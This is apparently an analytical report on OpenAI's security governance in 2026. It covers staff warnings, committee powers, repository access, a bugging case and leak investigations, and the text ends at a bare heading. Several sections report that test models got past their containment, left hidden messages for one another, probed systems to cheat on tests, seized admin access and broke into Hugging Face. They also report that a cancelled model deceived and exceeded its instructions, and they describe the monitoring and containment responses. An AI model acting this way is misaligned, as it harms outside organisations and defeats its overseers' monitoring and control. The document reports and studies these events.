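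The staff warnings more plausibly explain why the tightening began than why it later sped up. In the summer of 2024, Aschenbrenner's podcast interview and the news of the 2023 breach were both recent, and either might have persuaded executives to act. But executives were also developing o1 and had ordinary commercial reasons to hide its methods from Google and Anthropic. The only evidence that the warnings had an influence is their timing, while several people close to the company said that DeepSeek did. The business threat from DeepSeek probably made the rules stricter and sped up plans that already existed. A security manager with a finished plan would have found executives much easier to persuade in January 2025 than a year earlier.

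### The committee in 2026

The committee's formal powers grew again in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates who considered the restructuring a major loss for the public, lists the conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached. The committee, now part of the nonprofit that controls the company, can require measures to reduce risk, up to halting a model's release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

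Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had caused many others by asking for more information before its final review. This is the best evidence that the committee's power is real, although he gave no reasons for the delays, and it is unknown whether any of them concerned the protection of weights or secrets. He reported no pushback, so it is also unclear what would happen if management resisted.

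The watchdogs found no public sign that the committee had any staff. Its members are part-time directors, so they depend on the company for nearly all their information about it. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". If the term covers internal access rules, the committee could order stricter ones. The company's main written procedure for judging releases, the Preparedness Framework, dates from April 2025 and does not mention the committee's power to stop a deployment.

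The Hugging Face incident showed the effect of these gaps. OpenAI (2026) placed its review of the incident under the committee's oversight, but outsiders do not know whether the directors had heard of earlier escapes from test environments. Some months before, executives had told two worried employees that testing had to move quickly so that models could be released on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). In late September, while under heavy public pressure, OpenAI did delay a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns its researchers had raised about unauthorised behaviour by the model, not theft. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

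The OpenAI Foundation, as the controlling nonprofit is now called, has since appointed Paul Christiano to the committee. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on evaluating AI models for the US government. He votes on the nonprofit's board but is only an observer on the company's. The attorneys general had required a second director, after Kolter, with that kind of independence. Christiano still holds his government post, where he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI.

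### The access rules in 2026

OpenAI and one of Reuters' sources said the company had restricted access to sensitive work by November 2026, although employees had long complained about how much they could read in its main code repository.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI announced its August training pause together with new security protocols. The company then introduced stricter controls for its more capable models, including isolated test environments and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent, in both training and evaluation. These details come from a news article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California congressman. OpenAI's 2025 rules had mostly restricted people. The company now had to restrict its software in much the same way, because its own models had gained administrator access to its internal systems and read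 hundreds of stored credentials in the Hugging Face incident.

Internal AI tools also make it easier for employees to find information, because the tools can search company documents and collect it in minutes. According to a court filing that AsiaOne described, the engineer charged with planting the recording device had used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to look up which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. He has not been convicted. Such information would probably fall outside any research tent.

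## The warnings before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

Some months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed the company's top executives to say they thought it was not monitoring its newest models well enough during testing to gauge how sophisticated they were or keep them secure. The executives answered that testing had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said OpenAI added no protections afterwards.

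The New York Times saw the messages and published the story on 29 September 2026, about eleven weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Business Standard printed a short version, and the news site Phoenix (凤凰网) ran a longer summary in Chinese, *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026).

Reporters read the messages, so this exchange is better documented than Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo. The claim that nothing changed rests only on the accounts of the two employees, who spoke anonymously because they weren't authorized to discuss sensitive matters. Their jobs are unknown, and they may have been security staff, safety researchers or neither. They probably had no authority to delay a test themselves, or they would have had little need to email the president's office about it.

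They also said that colleagues had been raising similar worries for months. In other messages seen by the Times, employees asked whether the software OpenAI used for its daily security work had vulnerabilities. They said the company either ignored such questions or acted too slowly. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) recounts earlier staff complaints about security in general.

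Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the Times that the company was committed to security, took every report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns. He said it kept improving its practices as its models became more capable, but recognised that it needed to move faster. He did not dispute the emails in his reported remarks. His point about internal channels is somewhat beside the point, because the two employees had no trouble reaching the people in charge, who said no.

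The executives reportedly gave the release date as their reason for hurrying, which is as much a reason to shorten the tests as to start them promptly. There was also a safety case for hurrying, since a company that tests slowly also learns slowly what its models can do. More monitoring would not necessarily have caused much delay, though it would have taken staff and computing power that other teams wanted.

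### What happened in July

During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took some private data while looking for answers to the test. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems.

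GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of the activity came from a second, experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. The emails therefore don't match the incident perfectly. The executives had defended their haste by pointing to release dates, but the experimental model had none. The two employees had described a general weakness in OpenAI's testing, and it is not known whether they had this model or this test in mind. OpenAI began training the model in May or June, so it may not have existed when they wrote.

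### Who could have stopped the tests

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the dates of the warning signs. Several of them came before the break-in, and the people who handled them were not the executives who had answered the emails. In OpenAI's account the main steps were these:

- *8 May.* An agent, meaning a model that works through a task on its own, tried to get around the block on internet access and failed.
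- *Late May.* An internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- *27 June.* A monitoring tool raised an alert about odd activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- *5 to 7 July.* After an internal service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
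- *8 to 13 July.* The agents got back onto the internet within a day of the restart and then broke into Hugging Face.
- *19 July.* A new alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests. The next day it connected the activity to Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in on 16 July, and told the company. It told the public on 21 July.

The security team had real power in early July. Over a holiday weekend, it shut down a service that researchers relied on, apparently without asking the company's top leaders for permission.

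The handling of the 27 June alert is harder to blame on executives. The on-call staff looked into the alert and concluded that the test could continue, and as far as is known, nobody overruled them. Their conclusion is understandable, because a model in a hacking test is supposed to hack, so alarming activity may look like a sign that the test is working. The word "advised" in the report suggests that the decision belonged to somebody else, perhaps the researchers running the test, but it may just be loose wording.

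The sighting in late May failed as a warning for a different reason. By OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents either did not know in early July that the agents could leave each other messages or did not grasp what that meant. Someone at the company had noticed it more than a month earlier. When those leaders approved or accepted the restart of the tests on 7 July, they were fixing compromised software and did not realize that a group of models was also cooperating to get out. If they had known about the sighting and understood it, they might well have kept the tests closed. The restart was the most damaging decision in the sequence, and the person who made it has not been named publicly.

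*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarized the report as showing that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and that it was still reviewing how it handles such cases.

### Whether more monitoring would have helped

OpenAI's own findings mostly support the two employees. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the guardrails it uses in its products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It had run the test without some of those guardrails to measure the most that the models could do. That is a sound reason to switch off a filter that blocks a model from hacking, but not to stop monitoring the model, since an alarm that goes to a person doesn't affect the model's score.

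Investigators also ran a monitor retrospectively on the records of a training run that had contributed to the experimental model. They found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on, and that training had rewarded some of them. Someone reading the output of such a monitor could have seen this weeks before July.

OpenAI improved its monitor during the investigation, using what it then knew about the incident, so the version it had in the spring might have missed much of it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool did raise an alert, but the people who looked at it drew the wrong conclusion. Better monitoring would probably have given OpenAI more alerts and clearer ones, which would have made that mistake less likely but not impossible.

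Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that models under test escaped and attacked outside systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research nonprofit, blamed what he considered OpenAI's very poor security and sloppy training, but added that its rivals were not much better. 凤凰网 reports about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems broke into organisations or tried to, more than any other company is known to have had. Some of that difference may be because OpenAI looked harder, or published more, after July. Still, if companies with different executives had the same kind of accident, the reply to the two emails can't be the whole explanation.

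### Brockman, Stuckey and the security decisions

Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and Dane Stuckey, its CISO, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. Sam Altman was not deeply involved. The published accounts don't name the executives who answered the two emails, so it would be unfair to attribute the reply to either Brockman or Stuckey.

Stuckey worked directly with one of the most powerful people in the company. This arrangement should help a CISO when the president agrees with him, because the president can make any department comply. If the president disagrees, the CISO could go to Altman, who was not following the subject closely, or to the directors on the Safety and Security Committee, which would mean complaining about a colleague he works with every day.

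Brockman also has many concerns besides security. In July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, he faced journalists at a round table and avoided their questions because the investigation was still going on, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). In August he told Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, that her time at OpenAI was coming to an end, as The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* recounts. An executive who delivers that message has a say in the company's commercial side as well as its defences.

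OpenAI was also beginning to offer cybersecurity to others. In August and early September, the news list on its *Security* page had posts about the company's own incident alongside several on Daybreak, its programme for giving outside defenders AI models with strong hacking skills. Running Daybreak and protecting OpenAI both require people who understand security, and there are few of them. It is not known whether Daybreak took anybody away from protecting OpenAI itself.

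Stuckey's record in these months is mixed. In July researchers at Hacktron, a security firm, told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems with the help of an Anthropic model. OpenAI at first questioned their methods, and in a Slack channel that both sides could read, Stuckey belittled the lengths they had gone to. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the researchers, asked why a company would run its version of the Manhattan Project on Slack, and said the flaw could have given him full access to OpenAI employees' conversations.

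Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, had a different experience in September. His team had found a flaw that would let an attacker who controlled a person's device read all of that person's ChatGPT conversations. Their report made no progress in OpenAI's official bug bounty programme. Wardle then contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company, who replied promptly and got the problem to the right engineers. OpenAI fixed it and paid the team $500, which Wardle thought was low.

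Stuckey could get engineers to work on a repair when he took an interest in it. But Wardle needed his friends' help to get his attention, and a stranger with an equally serious report would have had to wait in the queue. The two employees had access and still got nowhere. OpenAI's formal channels seem to have worked badly for outsiders, and its informal ones worked well for people only when the right executive already agreed with them.

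Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of Abundant Security, told the Times that OpenAI's defences were about what he would expect of a research lab that had grown very quickly and cared more about beating its rivals than about protecting its infrastructure. He has a commercial interest in companies worrying about security, but the $500 payment suggests that OpenAI wasn't very worried about it.

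### What OpenAI changed in August

Besides pausing its reinforcement-learning training, OpenAI locked away the experimental model's weights and tightened its research systems. Its post of 26 August attributes the stronger safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and, as a separate reason, to the expected abilities of its next model, Astra. OpenAI had already published a post about those abilities on 7 August.

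The two reasons matter for judging how much weight a warning carried. OpenAI would probably have slowed down somewhat for Astra without the incident, but it is harder to say whether it would have slowed down as much. In what OpenAI has published, neither reason involves the two emails, which the executives had received months earlier.

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra only briefly. Sabin reported on 26 August that the company was holding the model back while it reviewed its safety practices. OpenAI set out its safeguards for the model on 1 September and released it that month.

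The product executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the production engineers to security infrastructure, reportedly for a time.

This gave security a lot of extra labour, but Stuckey did not gain control over it. Sottiaux decided when the work was done and the engineers could go back. A security team might reasonably resent this. It might equally be relieved, because rebuilding a test environment means changing software that those engineers own and understand.

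OpenAI organised its response around containment, monitoring, alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) and incident response. Security staff normally run containment and share incident response, while monitoring and alignment belong largely to researchers. OpenAI first treated the episode mainly as a security problem. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI later came to see the cause as models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. That correction is fair, because agents that will break into a stranger's servers to pass a test would be worrying even if they were perfectly contained. But it also means that new resources for preventing a repeat, such as extra computing power for monitoring models' written reasoning, did not go only to the security team.

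The plan to centralise incident response may have done more for the team's influence. One group saw agents breaking the rules in May, another handled an alert in June, and nobody connected the two. A central process would give whoever runs it both pieces of information and a much better argument for stopping a test.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July. OpenAI said that the team still existed. If the report was right, the company disbanded a group of risk specialists in the same month that its models got out, then assigned production engineers to the resulting problem.

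In late August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. Executives could once ignore an employee's emailed warning without consequence, but investigators may now read it, along with any reply. Some managers will answer more carefully as a result, and others will probably prefer to hear about problems in person.

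### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

In the last full week of September, OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past its new safeguards and reached the internet. A review then found earlier cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and began a wider review of their behaviour.

This was two months after the Hugging Face break-in and a month after the company published its plan to prevent another one. The August review found the earlier cases, but the work of a quarter of the production engineers was not enough to contain the next model.

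On Monday 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had dropped the model, though some outlets called this a delay. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, and people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

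OpenAI's researchers gave the reasons after testing the model internally. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it had done poorly on alignment tests. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Both faults resembled what had gone wrong in July.

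OpenAI gave up a launch in September after researchers raised concerns about a model, but earlier in the year it had kept to its launch dates when two employees raised concerns about testing. Several things had changed in between, and their effects can't be separated. OpenAI had accidentally attacked another company and was under investigation for it. The researchers could also point to test scores that compared the model with its predecessors, while the two employees had argued that the tests themselves were inadequate, which is much harder to prove in an email. It probably helped that the researchers' concerns came through the part of the company that judges models before release.

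Cancelling the model also cost OpenAI less than holding back its only new one would have. GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old, GPT-6 Sol and Luna had come out the week before, and OpenAI went on to release GPT-6.1 Sol. Cancelling was still expensive, since companies train flagship models to release them.

The Times published its story the next day. OpenAI had already answered the paper's questions, so the executives presumably knew that an article about ignored warnings was coming. That may have made the decision easier, but there is no evidence that it caused the decision, and the test results Jain described would have been reason enough.

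Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but objected to a private company making it. His objection also applies inside the company, where the researchers' concerns prevailed because management accepted them. If management had disagreed, the researchers would have needed the Safety and Security Committee's support. It isn't known whether the committee had any part in the cancellation.

The episode is only limited evidence that the security team has influence. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its behaviour, which safety researchers measure. A security manager who thought OpenAI was storing the model's weights carelessly would have had no comparable test score to show, and no warning of that kind is yet known to have stopped an OpenAI release.

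### How much of it lasted

The September pause in training lasted about a month. On 23 October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it was resuming with stronger defences. It had built offline environments for its models to work in, with several layers of protection, and then had its strongest models attack those environments. The models found ways to break out of the hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate.

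That was a better test than OpenAI had given its defences before July, when the models found the holes before the company did. It also meant security staff could support a warning by demonstrating that a model can get out, which is difficult to dismiss by pointing to a release schedule.

The new arrangements were still in place on 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described sealed environments for models in research, close monitoring of models that staff use inside the company, and a process for responding to and disclosing incidents. There is no sign that OpenAI had relaxed any of these by early December, though that is only a few weeks later.

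The extra staff are less likely to be permanent, since sprints end. In the sprint OpenAI announced on 2 November, researchers from Cathedral would work with the company's own teams, using OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses. OpenAI also announced bigger rewards for outsiders who report flaws, about a month after the Times had published what the company paid Wardle and Hacktron. It is not known how many of the engineers Sottiaux moved in August were still working on security by then. If most had gone back, the AI models may have been doing part of their security work, and a security team with cheap access to those models would need fewer borrowed people.

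None of the reporting describes a new power for Stuckey's team to stop a test. The team could already shut down a compromised service, as it did on 5 July, but that power proved too narrow because the tests started again two days later. Employees with a concern like the one in the two emails would still have to persuade an executive, in a company that had dismissed three safety researchers in October.

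Researchers will also ask for exceptions to the offline environments, because some research tasks are much easier with internet access and some can't be done without it. For the same reason, OpenAI had allowed its test environments limited ways to fetch outside software before July, and the agents used one of them to get out. If Sottiaux's side of the company decides on the exceptions, the people who want models finished will also decide how well to contain them. If Stuckey's side decides, his team will gain a veto that it uses every week, which may matter more to it than a rarely used right to block a launch.

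## Staff complaints about open access to OpenAI's code

Many employees had raised concerns before the two who emailed OpenAI's executives about testing. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, staff had been warning leaders and the board since before ChatGPT, and some concluded that management cared more about rivals than security. It is unclear how many of Reuters' five sources had complained themselves.

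In these older complaints, employees mostly objected to how much ordinary staff could read. They argued that controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology. If ordinary staff can read most of a company's work, a spy can get it through one recruit or one stolen account, without defeating the company's best defences.

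### The complaints and OpenAI's answers

OpenAI kept most of its code in a monorepo, a single shared repository. According to the five people, anybody who could open it could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI answered that it has separate, restricted repositories for sensitive work, and that the monorepo does not contain all of its code or the critical details of its models, such as the weights.

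That answer narrows the complaint without refuting it, since the employees had complained about many projects, not all of them. The main dispute is over training methods. Sources told The Wall Street Journal in September that the monorepo contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets", as quoted in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026). *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛* (张), a Chinese summary of the Journal's story, explains that these secrets make the models faster and more efficient, and that the same sources agreed the weights are kept elsewhere. OpenAI's "critical details" might include such methods or might mean only the finished models. If the Journal's sources are right, a thief could not run OpenAI's models but could learn to train good ones more cheaply, which a well-funded rival might value almost as much. Settling the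 question would require a list of the projects in each repository, which OpenAI has an obvious reason not to publish.

Employees also worried about research notes, many of which OpenAI used to keep on GitHub, where it hosts its code, and on Slack, its workplace chat. Notes can be more useful to a thief than code because they show which ideas worked and why. One of the five confirms that OpenAI has since tightened access, which is more convincing than the company's word alone. But neither the source nor the company gave a date, and the change may simply be the 2025 access rules. Restricting which employees can read a Slack channel also does little about flaws in the systems around it. Business Standard reported that outside researchers told The New York Times they had found bugs in 2026 that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications.

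Finally, Reuters' sources said OpenAI did not regularly review the environments in which it tests its models, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI replied that its internal tools now get regular reviews, and the word "now" suggests they previously did not. It is unclear whether "internal tools" includes the test environments. Events have supported this complaint better than the others, because OpenAI's models got out of a test environment in July 2026.

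Reuters also asked OpenAI about the view that management had failed to act. Spokesperson Elana Widmann replied that OpenAI is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and that its recent actions showed the security programme was working. Those actions can't show what happened to a complaint made in 2022.

### Why engineers want to see all the code

In a monorepo, an engineer who improves a piece of shared software can update every project that uses it at once and immediately see whether anything has broken. If each project had its own repository, the engineer would have to ask each team for access or wait for the team to make the change. A monorepo also lets a researcher whose experiment keeps failing look up how another group solved the problem without waiting for a reply.

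Reuters reported that the comparatively open practices of OpenAI and Anthropic encourage creative work and help them recruit. This makes restrictions awkward to propose, because the researchers who would lose access are the ones other companies are trying to hire, and a security manager can't show them the theft that a restriction prevented.

AI agents make open access to code both more useful and more dangerous. Plumb (2026) explains in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that agents can search a whole codebase, work out how its parts depend on each other and make changes across it. They do this better when all the code is in one place, so a company that breaks up its monorepo gets less benefit from its own products.

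AI agents increase the danger because they weaken some of the protection that the size of OpenAI's monorepo used to offer. Reuters described the monorepo as dense and complicated, which may have deterred some attackers. An intruder might have needed weeks to find anything valuable, giving the security team more time to notice. Erik Avakian, a former CISO for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that agents can find the important code much faster than a human attacker could. They would also help a disloyal employee, who might once have had to ask colleagues where to look and risk raising their suspicion.

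The complaint about the monorepo therefore became more serious between 2022 and 2026, even if OpenAI's access rules stayed the same. Managers who judged in 2022 that the convenience was worth the risk may have been right at the time, but they would still have needed to reconsider.

### One repository or many

On GitHub, read access applies to a whole repository. A company can require a particular engineer's approval for changes to a folder, but it can't hide that folder from someone who can read the rest. To restrict access to a sensitive project inside OpenAI's monorepo, engineers would have had to move the project out and repair whatever depended on it. A security team can recommend that, but it would need the cooperation of the people who own the code.

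To illustrate the benefit of the work, suppose a company has 800 engineers and 40 projects, and each engineer needs 3 of the projects. On average, 60 engineers then need each project (800 × 3 ÷ 40). The table compares three ways of storing the code, assuming that 60 people also work on each of the most secret projects.

| How the company stores its code | Projects that one stolen account exposes | Accounts that can open a given secret project |
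|---|---|---|
| One repository for all 40 projects | 40 | 800 |
| A separate repository for each project | 3 | 60 |
| One repository for 36 projects, and separate ones for the 4 most secret | 36 to 39 | 60 |

Full separation cuts the damage from one stolen account by more than 90 per cent, but it would achieve less in practice because projects share code. If 10 of the 40 projects were shared software that everyone needed, a stolen account would expose up to 13 projects. Sixty people could still read any given secret project, and a thief who wanted that project would target one of those people.

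The mixed arrangement resembles the one OpenAI described to Reuters. It protects the four secret projects as well as full separation does, and most engineers would hardly notice it. But one stolen account still exposes at least nine-tenths of the company's projects, so it matters a lot whether the company has picked the right four. That is hard because a method that turns out to be important next year may look like an ordinary experiment today. It would stay in the main repository, where all 800 engineers could read it, until someone noticed its value and had it moved.

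Whoever decides when to move a project has more influence over the company's secrets than the table suggests. A research lead will tend to wait because the team bears the inconvenience, while a security manager would probably move projects early and sometimes unnecessarily. It is not known who decides this at OpenAI.

Avakian thinks code with different levels of sensitivity may not belong in the same monorepo. But he advises security chiefs to start with AI agents' credentials, by finding out which account each agent uses and what that account can read, change or connect to. Companies can then give agents their own accounts, with narrow permissions that expire quickly. A security team could make this inventory of agents' accounts without asking anyone to rearrange their code, and it would give the team better evidence when it does ask.

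### How Hacktron reached the monorepo

On 25 July 2026, four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, outsiders got into OpenAI's monorepo. *Hacking OpenAI* (Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini, 2026) describes how the three researchers did it for their security firm, Hacktron. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that they are in India.

The researchers combined a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum, which another company hosts, with a flaw in OpenAI's own login system. This let them take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who had signed in to the forum, including some OpenAI employees. One employee's account was linked to the company's code on GitHub. The researchers used it to propose a harmless change to a document in the monorepo, to prove they had access, and then stopped. The work took them less than 72 hours. Their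 proposal was number 1,186,742. GitHub numbers such items in sequence, so the repository must have a very long history of work by a great many people.

The 2026 intrusion supports the employees' main point, that one ordinary account could let a stranger into the repository they had worried about. It reached the code through a customer forum, whereas the 2023 hacker got no further than reading a staff forum. The accounts could also be connected to Slack and email, which is relevant to the complaint about research notes, but the researchers did not try those routes.

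It is less clear how much a thief could have taken. Nobody has said whose account the researchers used, and its owner may have had unusually wide access. Plumb reports that they stopped short of reading the source code, while 张 writes that they read some files through ChatGPT and stopped when they realised the data might be sensitive. OpenAI's review of its GitHub records found only "limited reads" of information about the repository and of code changes. The researchers most likely read a small amount, because OpenAI had little reason to report reads that hadn't happened. This is all consistent with OpenAI's statement that it kept its most sensitive work in other repositories. Because the researchers reported themselves, the episode doesn't show whether OpenAI would have noticed a thief.

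OpenAI fixed its side of the problem about 14 hours after the first report. Deutscher dates these events to June, but the researchers' own timeline puts them in July. The Times reported that OpenAI initially disregarded outsiders who brought it flaws, whereas Jaiswal and colleagues thanked the company for its attention to detail and quick repair. Both accounts could be true if engineers fixed the flaw while others at OpenAI were still objecting to the researchers' methods, as Stuckey did on Slack.

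OpenAI had some reason to question those methods. Its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excluded the forum. The researchers also took over the employee's account a few hours after sending their first report, to show what the flaw made possible. OpenAI paid the $6,500 on 1 September and said the award was for the flaw on its own side, not for what they had done to the forum. The exclusion makes sense as a courtesy to the company that hosts the forum, but real attackers would ignore it, and a security team that relies on such a programme will hear least about the areas it excludes.

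The demonstration seems to have impressed management. According to the Journal, as relayed by 张, the Hugging Face incident and the Hacktron intrusion together prompted OpenAI to reassign engineers to defence. Brockman said the company's security audit had found several serious problems, which it had repaired. Employees had argued for years that one stolen account could expose too much, and the researchers could point to a numbered proposal in OpenAI's own repository. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three, described them as ordinary people with subscriptions to AI coding tools. Any executives who had assumed that only a foreign intelligence service could do this would have had to reconsider.

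### The recording device in the conference room

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had plugged it into a USB port about two days earlier. On 9 October, federal agents arrested an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to Human Resources Director's *OpenAI engineer charged with bugging executive conference room* (2026). The charge carries up to five years in prison, and he has not been convicted.

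Prosecutors allege that he used an internal tool to search for meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of leadership meetings, and that a new camera filmed him on 5 October looking behind the television. Reuters reported that he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture, and that his lawyers had not responded to a request for comment. The Justice Department did not accuse him or Saudi Arabia of spying.

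Several former employees told Reuters that the device did not surprise them. Their reaction is weak evidence for the complaints about code, because a hidden microphone records what executives say and would work even if access to the code were restricted. The alleged searches are closer to what the employees feared. If the allegations are true, an engineer with no role in those meetings could find out where and when they took place with a tool the company had given him.

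OpenAI said it had no indication that he had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. When all staff have permission to read the code, an engineer who reads about a project outside his own work has not accessed it inappropriately and has left little for an investigator to find. OpenAI's statement may therefore be accurate without showing how much any departing employee has read.

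The engineer had no authority to enter the room, but prosecutors say he planted a device there and later came back to check on it. By 2025, OpenAI had fitted fingerprint scanners to certain offices, but it is not known whether this room had one.

Once someone had found the device, the security staff responded well. They searched a bag that the engineer had left unattended and found a second, similar device. OpenAI used its own AI models to help trace the first one. The company told The New York Times that it coordinated the engineer's dismissal with the FBI, gradually reducing his access so as not to disrupt the investigation. In 2023, OpenAI's executives had not told the FBI about the forum breach. The change may owe as much to the circumstances as to a new attitude, since this incident involved a suspect on the company's own premises. Removing one suspect's access also causes the company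 almost no trouble, whereas removing 800 engineers' access to each other's work would annoy all of them.

### Will DePue's argument

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks competition explains why management resisted the complaints. He argued in a post on X that leaders of AI companies consider speed more important than security, "even from our greatest national adversaries", because the race is so close. On this view, a company that slows down to protect itself falls behind if its rivals do not, so executives could agree with a security warning and still reject the advice.

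OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 are a poor test of what the company would do for security alone, because by then continuing to train would also have hurt it in other ways.

The 2025 access rules are a better test of DePue's claim, because no known attack forced OpenAI to adopt them and they slowed its researchers. They are evidence against the claim, though OpenAI tightened them fastest once DeepSeek had become a worrying competitor. A company can fall behind by leaking its methods as well as by working slowly, so competition sometimes gives it a reason for secrecy. Competition gives it less reason to protect against a foreign government that would use stolen technology without selling a rival product. DePue may be right about that kind of theft, where the country would bear most of the loss, and wrong about theft that helps Google or a Chinese startup.

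According to 张, in September 2026 Sam Altman and other technology executives signed a call for a pause in AI development, arguing that it was moving faster than companies could safely control. Although the appeal seems to contradict DePue, it is roughly what his argument predicts, because an executive who felt free to slow down alone would have less need for a joint pause. Signing it also required little sacrifice.

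His argument is weakest where he treats speed and security as opposites, because security incidents also take up a company's time. Moving a few sensitive projects into separate repositories, or limiting what AI agents' accounts can read, would probably have taken less of the company's time than either of its training pauses, although neither measure would have stopped the Hugging Face break-in. Reuters' sources said that extra controls could complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public, but so could the theft of the secrets that make the shares valuable.

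DePue's argument is stronger when a security measure has a permanent downside. Breaking up the whole monorepo would slow most engineers every working day, and nobody could identify the thefts it had prevented. A security employee at OpenAI has a fair chance of getting four projects moved, but would probably have to wait for an incident much worse than Hacktron's to get the code split into forty repositories.

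## Leak investigations and the dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Security teams may struggle to slow down executives, who can usually ignore their warnings, but they have a good deal of power over other employees. They write the rules on sensitive information, monitor how employees use it and investigate leaks, and employees who break the rules can lose their jobs.

### How a leak investigation works

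An investigation usually begins with a news story containing something only insiders knew, or with an alert that an account has copied an unusual number of files. Investigators list everyone who could have seen the information, then check the access logs to see which accounts opened which files and when.

Access logs rarely narrow a leak to one suspect. Suppose 60 people can read a project's documents and three of those documents leak, each opened by the leaker and a random 24 of the others. The first leak leaves 25 suspects, the second about 11 and the third about 5. The innocent people who read the most stay on the list longest, and they may often include safety researchers, whose work takes them across many projects.

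Investigators search employees' messages. Employers can generally read email and chat on their own systems, and most warn staff that they may. They normally need an employee's consent to search a personal phone, although refusing may look like guilt. Interviews often involve a lawyer who represents the company rather than the employee, as when OpenAI questioned Aschenbrenner before dismissing him in 2024.

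Finally, the security team hands its findings to HR and legal. HR compares the conduct with the written policy and with the penalties other people received, lawyers consider whether the company could defend a dismissal in court, and a manager usually decides. If the conduct looks criminal, the company may also call the FBI, as OpenAI did over the recording device. Security staff can therefore supply the evidence for a colleague's dismissal without having any say in the penalty.

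In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff also use a special version of ChatGPT to investigate leaks. They give it news articles, and it can read internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. It suggests which files or channels contained the published information and who had access to them. A model can do this in minutes and can recognise a secret that a reporter has reworded, so a company can investigate minor stories as well as serious leaks. But the model produces only a list of people with access, and it has no record of spoken conversations. It is unclear whether the tool has caught anyone, or whether OpenAI used it in the case that became public that autumn.

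### The dismissals

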